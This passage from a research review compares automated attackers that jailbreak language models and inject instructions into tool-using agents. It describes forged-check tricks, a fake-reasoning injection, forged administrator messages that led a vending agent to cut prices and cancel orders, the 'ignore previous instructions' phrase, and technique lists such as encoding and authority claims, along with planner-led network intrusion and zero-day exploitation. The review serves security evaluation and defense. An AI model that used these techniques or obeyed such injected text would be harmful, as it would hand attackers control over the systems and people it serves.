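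The forged check works because the model accepts a false statement about what has already happened, much as the shop's assistant accepts what the cashier says. It is therefore also a poor example of harm spread over innocent messages.

The experiment also does not show that the attack needs several messages. Uchibeke removed the earlier messages, whereas Ha and colleagues combined them with the last one. The forged text may have been among the messages that Uchibeke removed. The 103 attacks with a forged check were replayed in full 1,441 times, about 14 times each, but there were only 532 last-message replays, or 14 each for 38 attacks. This suggests that in the other 65 attacks the forgery came earlier in the conversation. A fair test would put the forgery and the payment request together in one message.

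A check outside the model stopped every forbidden transfer in both formats. It compared each recipient with the list of allowed ones before any money moved, and it let 25,370 other payments through. Uchibeke's company develops this check, but he published the data and determined the outcomes from recorded transfers. The result doesn't show that all the attacks belong to one class, because the check blocks a forbidden transfer regardless of why the model requested it.

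### Categories that resist single messages

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader advantage for conversations. Its 10,389 attack scripts each contain two to six messages written in advance. In the five risk categories where single messages succeeded least often, six-message scripts raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points. The paper concludes that conversations reveal weaknesses that single messages miss.

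But the comparison favors the scripts. Song and colleagues trained models to write them and tested the results on several targets. They kept scripts that succeeded in at least 75% of trials, rewrote promising ones that fell short, and trained the models again on the successes. Another attack generator, ADV-LLM, wrote the single messages for the same goals, without an equivalent round of selection. Looking only at the five categories with the lowest single-message scores widens the gap further, since some of those scores were probably low by chance.

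Song and colleagues also ran a test without this selection. They took 50 new goals from a collection of single-message attacks and had their trained models turn each one into a conversation.

| Target | Original single message | 2–6 messages | 7–10 messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

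Using two to six messages gained between 3 and 13 points, much less than 44.8. Even this comparison favors the conversations, because a trained attacker wrote them while the single messages stayed as they were. Longer conversations didn't always help either, as success on Llama 3.1 8B fell when the scripts grew beyond six messages.

If attacks in a risk category succeed only through conversation, they may exploit a new weakness, or one that a single message could also trigger but less easily. Rewriting the successful scripts as single messages, and allowing as many tries as the conversations had, would help show which explanation is right.

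MultiBreak's scripts don't need a planner during the attack, or even a reply from the target. Song and colleagues ran X-Teaming once per goal against GPT-4.1 mini. It succeeded on 49.9% of goals, compared with 71.0% for the scripts. The scripts benefited from earlier selection, so this doesn't show that planning is useless.

To measure what a planner adds, we have to compare attackers that both hold conversations. X-Teaming and Crescendo both do, and they had about the same success rate in Zhang and colleagues' repeated runs. In Mastermind's ablation, both versions used several turns, and adding the planner raised success from 30% to 46% on 50 goals. Conversation length can't easily explain that gain, but the planner was a different model from the executor, and the test didn't show whether the extra successes came from a different fault.

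## Attacks on tool-using agents

An agent that uses tools such as email or a browser reads a lot of text that neither its user nor its developer wrote, and it can mistake some of that text for instructions. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, distinguish two forms. In a direct injection, the user writes a message meant to override the developer's instructions, as the false cashier does when asking the shop's assistant for the discount code. In an indirect injection, the instruction is in outside material that the agent reads during another task.

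Suppose the shop lets its assistant read customers' emails and issue refunds. An email about a late parcel could contain an instruction to send a refund to a stranger's account. If an employee then asked for a summary of the day's emails, the assistant could read the instruction and send the money.

### What an agent's record shows

Unlike a chat transcript, which shows only what a model wrote, an agent's record also shows which tools it called, in what order, with what inputs and with what effect. If an attack makes an agent issue a refund, a program can find the refund in the shop's accounts without relying on a judge's opinion of the text. AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, scores attacks this way.

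Failed attacks are also useful when developers can see where they stalled. ASPIRE, the attacker designed by He and colleagues at Google, records whether the agent retrieved the planted text, planned to act on it, called the tool and caused the effect. In their example of a planted calendar entry, the agent read the entry in all four tests but sent an email in only two.

An agent can comply with an attack without causing the intended harm. *T-MAP* sorts attacks into refusals, tool errors, partial successes and fully realized harm. Its attacker normally tracks which tool calls have worked after which others. Without that information, refusals rose by only about one percentage point, but errors rose from 11% to 20% of attacks and fully realized harm fell from 58% to 46%. The agent was almost as willing to comply, but more of the actions requested by the attacks failed.

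### GPT-Red, a flat attacker

OpenAI described GPT-Red in July 2026. The attacker began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned through self-play, in which an attacker and its defenders train against each other. Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks a task, a defender, a harmful goal and a place for the attack, such as one search result.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack and revises it after trying it on the defender.
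3. GPT-Red submits a final version. It earns nothing if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The defender does the task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Training used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

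In GPT-Red, as Wallace and colleagues describe it, one model considers possible approaches, writes the attack to a file, tests it and edits it. It can plan a good deal along the way. In one example, it wrote a program that tried five variants of an attack on the defender, five times each. But GPT-Red, like GOAT, is flat because the model that picks the approach also carries it out. It responds well to high-level advice about strategy, so someone could put a planner above it, but Wallace and colleagues report no such test.

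The comparison between GPT-Red and people used scenarios from a 2025 public competition in prompt injection, with the human-written attacks removed. Models then wrote new attacks against GPT-5.1. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as the people had. It did much better when it could try drafts on the defender. GPT-Red, with the same tool, did best, and it also beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of test calls. Some of the advantage over people therefore comes from testing drafts, and training adds to it.

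A second comparison used ten data-theft scenarios against a coding agent. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 had the same tools, and both could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. Over three runs each, they made similar progress on the easier scenarios. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. This suggests that training helped GPT-Red succeed in harder scenarios within the budget, although GPT-5.5 might have succeeded with a larger one.

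### An attack that its designers had not supplied

Early in training, GPT-Red used an old attack, telling defenders to ignore their previous instructions. Later it learned to plant text that resembled the defender's private reasoning, and the defender acted on the planted conclusions as if they were its own. Wallace and colleagues call this attack "independently novel" at the time of its discovery because GPT-Red found it separately from Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, whose work was concurrent.

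Some evidence suggests that the attack exploits a separate weakness. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 to give system and developer instructions priority over less trusted text, yet it resisted only 5.2% of a set of these fake-reasoning attacks. That earlier training had not fixed the weakness, which would be expected if fake reasoning belonged to a different class of attack. GPT-5.6, whose training included GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%. However, the test set came from an attacker that specialized in this approach, and GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways. A cleaner test would be to train one model on fake-reasoning attacks alone and check which other attacks stopped working.

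GPT-Red is the leading example of an automated adversary finding something new without a hierarchy. After enough training against defenders that kept changing, a single process found an attack that nobody had listed for it. A planner might still have found the same attack with less compute, or found others that GPT-Red missed.

GPT-Red didn't always need new attacks. It targeted an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, adding false information that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

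Wallace and colleagues warn that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. The human attacks from the 2025 competition seem to contain few of these, because GPT-5.6 resisted all of them after the researchers corrected one grading error. This is close to a repair test in one direction, since training that included GPT-Red's successful attacks also stopped the human ones. But people wrote those attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6, which had also received other safety training.

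### Collapse against a single defender

Preliminary experiments with GPT-Red used only one defender, and the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Self-play creates some pressure against this, because the attacker's success rate drops when the defender learns to resist an attack and recovers only when the attacker finds another that works. But the new attack may just be a better version of the old one.

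Wallace and colleagues found that training the attacker against many defenders helped, especially when those defenders resisted different attacks. A single trick no longer worked on all of them, so the attacker had to probe each one for its own weaknesses. In one demonstration, they trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which shows that the attacker had adapted to its targets. This does not show how many faults it had found, because two models with the same fault may be vulnerable to different wordings.

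A planner usually avoids repetition because it is instructed to try something different. GPT-Red is instead designed to make repetition less rewarding. This method doesn't rely on a language model to judge whether two strategies differ, but it does need a varied set of defenders.

According to Damianakis and Psounis, RL-Hammer, one of the flat attackers in the PIPETTE repair experiments, also tends to settle on one pattern. They cite an experiment that shows how such narrowness can harm a defense. Researchers added machine-generated injections to a model's safety training, but the injections clustered around two templates. An unfamiliar family of attacks then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

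### A strategy library above the attacker

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, argue that trained attackers such as RL-Hammer beat PAIR and similar programs because training lets them accumulate experience. Their attacker, PIMiner, stores that experience as text. For each task, a router selects up to three strategies from a library. The attacker can use one, combine several or invent another, and has up to ten attempts. It also receives its earlier attempts at the task and a summary of what happened on other tasks in the same test.

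After each batch, another component, the digester, sorts the successful attacks by how they worked. It adds a strategy to the library only if no existing one describes the mechanism. It also uses failed attacks to narrow its description of when each strategy works.

Wang and colleagues tested PIMiner's parts on 21 scenarios from IPI Arena, a collection based on the same 2025 competition, and averaged the results over four targets that PIMiner had not trained on. Removing both the library and the memory of other tasks lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and 18 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each kind of memory also helped on its own.

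Knowing the strategies affected the attacker's success much more than having a separate router choose among them. Adding the router lowered the success rate by 1.2 points with Haiku and raised it by 7.5 points with Sonnet. Its clearer benefit was shortening the attacker's input, by 43% with Haiku and 61% with Sonnet.

PAIR also improved when it received strategies from the library. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker and GPT-4o mini as the target, its success rate rose from 14% to 52%, or from about 3 to 11 of the 21 scenarios. A router chose the strategies, but it had a small effect in the other experiment, which suggests that most of the gain came from the strategies themselves.

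Wang and colleagues also compared PIMiner with other attackers on InjecAgent, an older set of injection tests.

| Target | PAIR | RL-Hammer | PIMiner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 24% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1% | 96% | 100% |

PIMiner scored far higher than PAIR but had almost no room to beat RL-Hammer. Wang and colleagues took the rivals' scores from an earlier paper and ran PIMiner on only 30 tasks, so the four-point gap on GPT-5 nano means little. PIMiner's practical advantage is that its library also works on new targets, whereas attackers such as RL-Hammer often need fresh training for each one.

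Starting from an empty library, PIMiner found seven strategies. Two accounted for about 80% of the stored examples. One presents the harmful action as a required step in a procedure, and the other forges a new message from the user. Some rarer strategies appeared against only one target. For example, all eight examples of a strategy that imitates an already trusted person came from attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This could mean that the targets have different weaknesses, or that PIMiner stopped looking once another strategy had worked.

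Wang and colleagues say that PIMiner automates the discovery and refinement of strategies derived from techniques already in the public literature, and they don't claim to have found a new kind of attack. In this case, the attacker with a strategy library organized known ideas, while GPT-Red's designers say their flat attacker found a novel attack.

### Choosing what to test before writing the attack

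ASPIRE separates strategy from execution more strictly than PIMiner does. Its planners first choose a consequence, an injection method and an environment, for example an unauthorized email caused by a fake to-do item in a calendar. A separate component then writes the planted text and the ordinary user request that leads the agent to read it. He and colleagues separate the two jobs to keep the search from narrowing to rewordings of one attack.

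ASPIRE has two planners. One explores untested combinations, and the other builds on combinations that have worked or come close. In results that Damianakis and Psounis cite for each planner working alone, the exploring planner succeeded in 40.0% of tests and found 81 unique vulnerabilities, while the other succeeded in 45.5% and found 24. A planner's goal can therefore matter a lot, even when the division between planner and executor stays the same.

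The scoring also favored the exploring planner, which searches for new combinations of consequence, method and environment, because ASPIRE counts each one as a vulnerability. ASPIRE's separate count of working methods is harder to inflate, because reusing a calendar attack on a mailbox doesn't raise it.

### Working through a list of techniques

AutoPI, which Damianakis and Psounis introduced in November 2026, takes its strategies from a fixed list, their PIAtlas taxonomy, which divides injections into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each task, AutoPI first tries a standard injection. If that fails, a language model goes through the sub-techniques in turn and writes one injection for each. When an injection fails, the model revises it up to three times, using a judge's explanation of what went wrong. AutoPI stops at the first success.

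This is a very simple hierarchical attacker. Its upper level works down a list, like the planner that tries each of eight customer framings once, and doesn't reorder the list based on how the target responds.

Damianakis and Psounis also ran AutoPI without the list. That version only revises the standard injection, so it is close to a flat control with the same language models. They gave both versions 529 attempts per task on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The flat version broke 67.0% of tasks using 20 techniques, and the version with the list broke 42.9% using 31. The flat version found no new techniques after attempt 100, by which point the version with the list had found 24 of its 31.

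This is some of the best evidence that a strategy level can widen a search, though the wider search produced fewer successful attacks. But the two versions differ in the information they receive as well as in design. The list gives the writer a definition and usually an example of each technique, while the flat version starts from an injection written for AgentDojo. Almost all of the flat version's successes kept a technique from that starting text. When Damianakis and Psounis reused the same text on IPI Arena, where it fitted poorly, the flat version broke 12 of 41 scenarios and the version with the list broke 14.

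It would be useful to also test a flat attacker with the whole list in its instructions. If it also reached about 31 techniques, the list would explain the wider coverage, but if it kept returning to the same few, the explanation would be the program that enforces the order.

### How AutoPI compares with other attackers

Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with PIMiner and two other attackers. CtH ("Climbing the Hill") trains by reinforcement learning against increasingly resistant targets. AutoDojo uses a language model to improve its injections and needs no training. The success rates below cover three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks because AutoDojo doesn't support the fourth.

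| Attacker | Tasks broken | Techniques, of 34 | Sub-techniques, of 132 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AutoPI with the list | 73.6% | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI without the list | 86.9% | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 81.7% | 22 | 48 |
| CtH | 96.9% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% | 21 | 38 |

The success rates are from runs with roughly equal compute, including training, except that AutoDojo used about three times its share. The technique counts come from longer runs. AutoPI covered the most techniques in those runs, even though all three rivals had more than an equal share of compute. CtH broke the most tasks, but over 99% of its successful injections claimed some kind of authority.

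AutoPI's lead in coverage is smaller when each attacker has the same number of successes. With 98 successes each, AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5. On IPI Arena, AutoPI came last with 8.8 techniques, compared with 16.9 for PIMiner and 13.5 for CtH. Only a few attacks succeeded there, and each of PIMiner's successful attacks combined about five techniques, while AutoPI's used fewer than two.

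On AgentDojo, six techniques, including encoding the text, switching languages and using a fictional setting, worked for AutoPI with the list but for none of the three rivals. Three others worked for at least one rival but not for AutoPI with the list: splitting the instruction into fragments, rewording it and appealing to emotion. AutoPI without the list succeeded with one of those three. Each of the 34 techniques worked for at least one attacker, but no attacker succeeded with all of them. AutoPI with the list may have missed some because it stopped at its first success and left most ways of disguising text until late.

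Damianakis and Psounis did not run RL-Hammer because the baselines they chose had reported results at least as good as those of earlier attackers. They could not run GPT-Red because its code is not public. As a result, nobody has compared the flat attacker that produced the novel fake-reasoning attack with the attacker that has the widest measured coverage.

Different techniques may also exploit the same fault. For each task that AutoPI had broken, Damianakis and Psounis replayed one successful injection against three defenses that restrict an agent's actions. On the 351 tasks that all three defenses support, between 2.6% and 8.3% of the injections still worked. A single defense could therefore stop attacks that used many different techniques. But the defenses are too broad to show that all the attacks had one cause. They can block an action whatever led the agent to attempt it, and they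 lowered the agent's performance on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. AutoPI also had no chance to adapt its attacks to the defenses.

### Can a list register something unforeseen?

PIAtlas guides AutoPI's search and supplies the categories used to score it. To avoid crediting AutoPI merely for following instructions, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label every attacker's injections without knowing which attacker or intended technique had produced them. But the labels still come from PIAtlas, so if an injection works in a way the list doesn't cover, the labeler has to leave that feature out or file it under the nearest category.

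AutoDojo succeeded four times against Claude Haiku 5.5, each time with the same text, which stated the harmful request without disguise. Three separate runs of the labeler assigned this text the same technique but not the same sub-technique. The score therefore credits AutoDojo with one technique and no sub-techniques, which is inconsistent because every technique is supposed to consist of sub-techniques.

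Fake reasoning would probably be classed with forged system messages, as a way of disguising where text comes from. AutoPI's score would show that the attack had worked, but not that it was unexpected. If a fix for forged system messages didn't stop fake reasoning, developers would need to know, but grouping the two attacks together would hide that difference.

AutoPI can load an expanded list without changes to its code, but somebody has to notice the new technique first. PIMiner's digester tries to do this automatically by creating a strategy when a successful attack fits none of the existing ones, although a language model decides what fits.

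A fixed list of attack techniques helps testers compare attackers and find known techniques the attackers have neglected. To look for unexpected attacks, testers could set aside successful attacks that don't fit the list well, repair the target against the listed techniques, and then retry the attacks they had set aside. An attacker that isn't limited to the list, such as GPT-Red, could then search the repaired target for other weaknesses.

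### Counting sequences of actions

T-MAP counts distinct tool-call sequences, which doesn't require a list of techniques. Its attacks are direct requests from a malicious user, not planted text. It fills a grid of eight risks by eight styles, similar to EvoFlint's archive, by adapting successful prompts from one cell to another.

Two components guide the changes. One diagnoses why the old prompt worked and why the prompt in the new cell failed, and the other is the record of which tool calls have worked after which others. *T-MAP* reports the results of removing each one.

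| Version | Attacks with fully realized harm | Distinct successful sequences |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full attacker | 58.4% | 23.88 |
| Without the record of tool calls | 45.7% | 21.38 |
| Without the diagnosis | 49.8% | 21.13 |

The figures are averages over five sets of tools. Each component seems to add about 2.5 sequences, only slightly more than the difference between two results for the same attacker. The full attacker found 21.80 sequences in a separate comparison, about two fewer than in this one. Much of the variety may come from having more successes, since removing the record of tool calls reduced successes by 22% but distinct sequences by only 10%.

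The gap between T-MAP and simpler searches is larger. An evolutionary search without T-MAP's two components found 12.80 distinct sequences, and a search that refined each prompt using its own failures found 9.20. However, neither component is a planner that chooses an approach for an executor, so the results are about using an agent's record well, not hierarchy.

A more revealing test let agents combine tools from different services, such as email and a program that runs code. About 46% of T-MAP's distinct sequences crossed between services, compared with 14% to 23% for the other methods. Such sequences can reveal harm that no single service could cause. A developer who tested each service separately would miss them, regardless of the attacker's design.

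### Testing the conditions behind a failure

*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) presents AHA, an attacker that tries to establish why an attack works. One component proposes a cause, along with the condition that makes the failure possible and an observation that would refute the explanation. A second component then writes the attack. This clearly separates strategy from execution, and fixing the explanation first prevents the program from inventing one afterwards to fit a successful attack.

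One hypothesis is that an agent will accept a claim of ownership without proof if nothing else checks authorization before a privileged action. The hypothesis fails if the agent verifies who the owner is. A third component compares the agent's record with the hypothesis, and here it recorded eight confirmations and no refutations. AHA keeps a hypothesis only if it has at least three confirmations, including a successful attack, and confirmations sufficiently outnumber refutations.

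Mao and colleagues ran AHA on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, each with three underlying models, in three sets of test scenarios, for 18 settings in all. They grouped the 117 explanations AHA kept into eight families. One family, false claims of authorization, worked in 15 of the 18 settings, while another, fictional framing, worked in only two. Descriptions were only slightly more similar within a family (0.28 on average) than between families (0.22), so the families overlap and eight is not a firm count of separate causes.

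They then froze the explanations and allowed one attack on each new task. AHA succeeded on 47.0% of tasks, compared with 32.8% for the best rival. However, AHA used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for its research, while the rivals used Qwen 3.7 Max for their search. In a comparison against one of the target models under Claude Code, AHA also used Qwen. It tied for first in one set of scenarios, led by about 11 points in another and led by a single task in the third. The stronger research models may therefore account for much of the original gap.

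The ablations are more informative about AHA's design. Removing the observation that could refute each hypothesis lowered success on new tasks by an average of 13.4 points. AHA also has a critic that reviews the collected explanations every ten rounds. In one setting, removing the critic lowered success during the search only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered success on new tasks by 17.8 points. An attacker can therefore do well during its search and still learn little that carries over to new tasks. The ablations show that checking explanations helps, but they don't compare AHA with a flat attacker that checks its explanations in the same way.

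Mao and colleagues also used the explanations to design one patch for each family, aimed at the condition that made its attacks possible. The patch for false claims of authorization checks permission before a privileged action. The patch for harm spread over several innocent-looking steps checks their combined effect. They then replayed each family's attacks against its own patch. Attack success fell in all seven families that occurred in those scenarios, by an average of 36 points.

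With all the patches applied, the average attack success rate fell by 41 percentage points, to 36.7% on Claude Code and 33.3% on Codex. That was about 14 points lower than with the best general-purpose defense. The explanations were therefore useful for finding places to intervene, although about a third of the attacks still worked.

This is closer to a repair test than a count of techniques or action sequences is, but it doesn't show that the families are separate classes. To find out, Mao and colleagues would have to test every family's attacks against every patch. If the patch for false authorization also stopped the attacks that use forged trust signals, those two families would belong together. A flat attacker could then search the fully patched agents, and any new success would point to a cause that AHA's hypotheses had missed or a patch that didn't fully work.

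## Planner and executor attackers in simulated networks

A tool-using agent's record shows what the agent did, but researchers still have to work out where a failed attack stalled. Simulated computer networks make this easier. The simulator knows the state of every machine, or host, so it can log each stage the attacker reaches, and no judge has to interpret a text. The stages usually run as follows:

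- Discovery: the attacker learns that a host exists.
- Scanning: it learns what services the host runs.
- Compromise: it gains ordinary user access to the host.
- Escalation: it turns that access into full control.
- Impact: it disrupts the host's work.

An attacker that never gets beyond user access and one that takes full control but never disrupts anything both have a success rate of 0%, but their stage logs differ.

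### Two designs, three networks

In *No One Architecture Fits All*, Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used these stages to compare two hierarchical attackers. In both, a planner reads a summary of the network and issues a subgoal that specifies a tactic, a network zone and a risk level. An executor then chooses an action at every step. Both levels are policies trained by reinforcement learning in one design and language models with no training for the task in the other.

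The attackers faced trained defenders in three simulated networks. One was CAGE-4, a company network from a public cyber-defense challenge, where the defender was H-MARL, a team of trained agents. The other two were networks of 100 and 1,010 hosts in a simulator called Cyberwheel. The trained attacker design had three versions that differed in when the planner acted, and the language-model design had three versions that used different models. Running all six versions in each network made 18 configurations of 200 episodes each, or 3,600 episodes. An episode counted as a success if the attacker disrupted at least one host.

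The table compares the best trained version in each setting with the two stronger language-model versions, Foundation-Sec (a model specialized in security) and gpt-oss. "Control" is the share of episodes in which the attacker gained full control of a host.

| Setting | Trained: control | Trained: disruption | Foundation-Sec: control | Foundation-Sec: disruption | gpt-oss: control | gpt-oss: disruption |
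|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CAGE-4 | 81.5% | 78.5% | 96.0% | 18.0% | 100.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 hosts | 89.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 33.5% |
| 1,010 hosts | 3.5% | 0.0% | 91.0% | 55.0% | 44.5% | 19.5% |

The trained design won clearly in the first two settings and failed completely in the third. With 200 episodes, the standard error of each rate is at most about 3.5 percentage points, so random variation across episodes can't explain the gaps.

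All 18 configurations reached compromise in every episode, so they differ in the last two stages. In CAGE-4, the language models took full control of hosts but rarely used that control. On the 1,010-host network, the trained attackers stopped one stage earlier. They discovered an average of 21 to 50 hosts per episode but almost never turned user access into full control. Full control was possible on this network, since Foundation-Sec achieved it in 91% of episodes.

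The third language model, DeepHat, ranks very differently depending on which stage of the attack a tester measures. It compromised 7.8 hosts per episode in CAGE-4, more than any other attacker, but disrupted none.

The two Cyberwheel networks differ in more than size, so the results don't establish that trained attackers suit small networks and language models suit large ones. The larger network has no connections that would let an attacker move between its parts, its episodes last 150 steps instead of 100, and its defender was trained separately. Shaikh and colleagues also didn't systematically test other rewards for the trained attackers, and a different reward might have taught them to escalate.

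Luck in training could matter too. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, retrained KEEP, another CAGE-4 defender, from three random starting points. The average scores ranged from −317 to −190, a far wider spread than from rerunning one finished copy. Trained attackers may vary as much. All three trained versions failed on the 1,010-host network, so a single unlucky run probably doesn't explain that result, but it could explain smaller differences between versions.

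The 1,010-host result also shows why failed attacks are weak evidence that a network is safe. The trained attackers failed in all 600 of their episodes there, so by the 3/n rule, attackers like these would succeed at most about 0.5% of the time. But a different attacker disrupted the network in more than half of its episodes. A tester who had run only the trained attackers might have declared the network safe.

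### Scrambling the plan

Shaikh and colleagues also tested whether the plan affected the executor's actions. They scrambled the subgoals that the trained planner sent to its executor in CAGE-4, counted the executor's actions again, and got identical counts. The order or targets of the actions could in principle have changed without changing the counts, but the defender would then have responded differently, which would almost certainly have changed the counts.

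The most successful attacker in CAGE-4 was hierarchical in design but behaved like a flat one. Success rose from 68.5% when the planner acted every ten steps to 78.5% when a learned rule decided when it acted. Shaikh and colleagues attribute the increase to differences between the executors, which they trained separately, rather than to better-timed planning.

The executor in CAGE-4 may have ignored its instructions because it earned points for damage in its own part of the network and none for following the subgoal. Belaire and colleagues' executor, by contrast, earned part of its reward for matching the planner's guide.

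Every claim that a hierarchy helped should come with this check, because researchers may otherwise credit a planner for what the executor would have done anyway. The check takes little work, since nobody has to retrain the attacker. In the shop, a tester could tell the executor to pose as an auditor when the plan calls for a customer with a billing complaint. If the executor still complains about the bill, its behavior doesn't depend on the plan.

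A fall in success after scrambling would be harder to interpret, because an executor that has only received sensible plans may do badly with nonsense. A better test would swap in a sensible plan from another episode, or use one fixed plan throughout. If success fell in both cases, the executor probably needs a plan that suits the situation.

Shaikh and colleagues report the check only for the trained attacker in CAGE-4, so the plans may have mattered in Cyberwheel or to the language models. The study compares 18 configurations, all with a planner and an executor. Without a flat attacker as a control, it can't show whether having a hierarchy helps.

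### Flat attackers in similar simulations

Hassan, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *DYNAS*, trained one two-level attacker and three flat ones on four simulated networks. With defenses active from the start of training, the two-level attacker earned a positive average return on all four networks, while the flat attackers lost points in all 12 combinations of attacker and network. But when the researchers introduced the defenses in stages, every attacker earned a positive return on every network, so the flat attackers had needed an easier start to training, rather than a planner, to earn positive returns.

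The two-level attacker may still have an advantage when conditions change. Hassan and colleagues trained all four attackers without intrusion detection, then switched it on for the test. On two of the networks, the two-level attacker captured 26% and 30% more sensitive hosts than the best flat attacker. The split may not explain the whole gain, because the two-level attacker's upper level also carries a memory from step to step and receives the network's average detection level.

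In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap. Their planner, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, reads a summary of earlier attacks and writes a complete strategy. A second model, which receives no training, turns the strategy into a program that runs the attack. They compared this attacker with a flat one that learned to choose each action directly. The table gives the average scores of two of the four CAGE-4 defenders and the Cyberwheel defender, so lower scores mean stronger attacks.

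| Defender | Standard scripted attacker | Flat trained attacker | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KEEP (CAGE-4) | −202 | −311 | −499 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert (CAGE-4) | −133 | −272 | −598 | −850 |
| Cyberwheel defender | 4,575 | −66 | 2,108 | 36 |

Training clearly made the planner more effective, but whether it outperforms the flat attacker is less clear. Even the untrained planner beat the flat attacker against all four CAGE-4 defenders, although the planner's scores leave out runs in which its program crashed. Some of this advantage probably comes from writing programs. In a published CAGE-4 example, the program adjusts the simulator's standard attacker, which can already carry out an attack, whereas the flat attacker had to learn this by trial and error. In Cyberwheel, however, the flat attacker did slightly more damage than the trained planner.

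Masukawa and colleagues say their attacker discovered "novel behaviors", such as avoiding decoys and favoring hosts it already controls. These behaviors are new compared with fixed scripts, but the flat trained attacker may have learned them too, especially in Cyberwheel, where the defender does well by luring attackers to decoys.

A simple attacker can reproduce much of Trident's damage once someone knows what to change. Rice and colleagues wrote a fixed attacker by hand in the format that Trident's planner uses, with no search and no language model. It moves to full control faster than the standard attacker and returns more often to hosts it already holds. Against H-MARL Expert, it lowered the score from −136 to −843, close to the −850 reached with Trident's trained planner. Against KEEP, it reached −1,116, well short of Trident's −2,084. Like Crescendo, this attacker is flat because its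 designers chose the strategy in advance. Attacking H-MARL this way therefore doesn't require a planner, though a planner may help to find the attack.

These scores also measure more than damage, because CAGE-4 deducts a point whenever the defender orders a host restored, even if no attacker had reached it. Rice and colleagues found that these deductions made up 41% of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker, but only 7% against their own attacker. Counting disrupted hosts, as Shaikh and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

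### A language model above a trained executor

Three of the researchers had built or supported an earlier hybrid of the two designs. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (May 2026), Shaikh, Bastian and Shah put an untrained language model above an executor trained by reinforcement learning. The planner acted every 20 steps and whenever an action failed. They tested the hybrid, and each half on its own, against H-MARL in CAGE-4.

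| Attacker | Episodes with a compromised host, of 200 |
|---|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B as planner, trained executor | 200 |
| Foundation-Sec as planner, trained executor | 188 |
| Best language model alone (QwQ-32B) | 60 |
| Foundation-Sec alone | 13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B alone | 2 |
| Trained executor alone | 0 |

The executor alone had hardly learned to attack. It repeated a single discovery action at nearly every step, so these numbers are weak evidence that neither half works without the other. The researchers had designed the executor's reward for the hybrid, including a bonus for following the planner's intent, and didn't adjust it when they removed the planner. They say the result isn't the best a trained attacker could do alone.

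The later comparison of the two designs supports that caution. Its trained attacker disrupted hosts in 78.5% of episodes in the same simulator, even though the executor did not use the plan. So an executor can learn to attack without useful strategic advice, at least with a suitable reward.

In the hybrid, the planner also names the host to attack, so removing the planner takes away the choice of target along with the strategy, much as removing it from the dialogue attacker took away the goal. A fairer control would replace the planner with a simple rule that picks a target. Scrambling the hybrid's plans would also help, because its executor was rewarded for following them, unlike the executor in the later comparison.

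### A planner with a team of specialists

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, tested attackers on real software instead of simulated networks, running it in isolation so that no users were at risk. They used 14 faults in web applications, all published after their GPT-4 model's training data ended. A planner explored the site and a manager sent in specialists, each with documents about one type of fault. The attackers didn't receive a description of the fault.

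Within five attempts, the team exploited 42% of the faults (about six), twice as many as a single GPT-4 agent (about three). The team succeeded in 18% of individual attempts, 4.3 times the single agent's rate.

Zhu and colleagues don't list which faults the single agent exploited, so we don't know which ones only the team exploited. If the counts are six for the team and three for the single agent, the team exploited at least three that the single agent didn't. A difference of three is too small to rule out chance. Even if the team also exploited every fault the single agent did, the p-value would be 0.25.

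Both attackers had five attempts per fault, but an attempt by the team could involve far more work. In one published example, the manager called on three specialists, and each made three runs. A team attempt cost $4.39 on average. Zhu and colleagues don't give the single agent's cost under the same conditions, but in earlier work, a single agent that received a description of the fault cost $3.52 per attempt. The dollar budgets may therefore have been similar, but the paper doesn't establish this.

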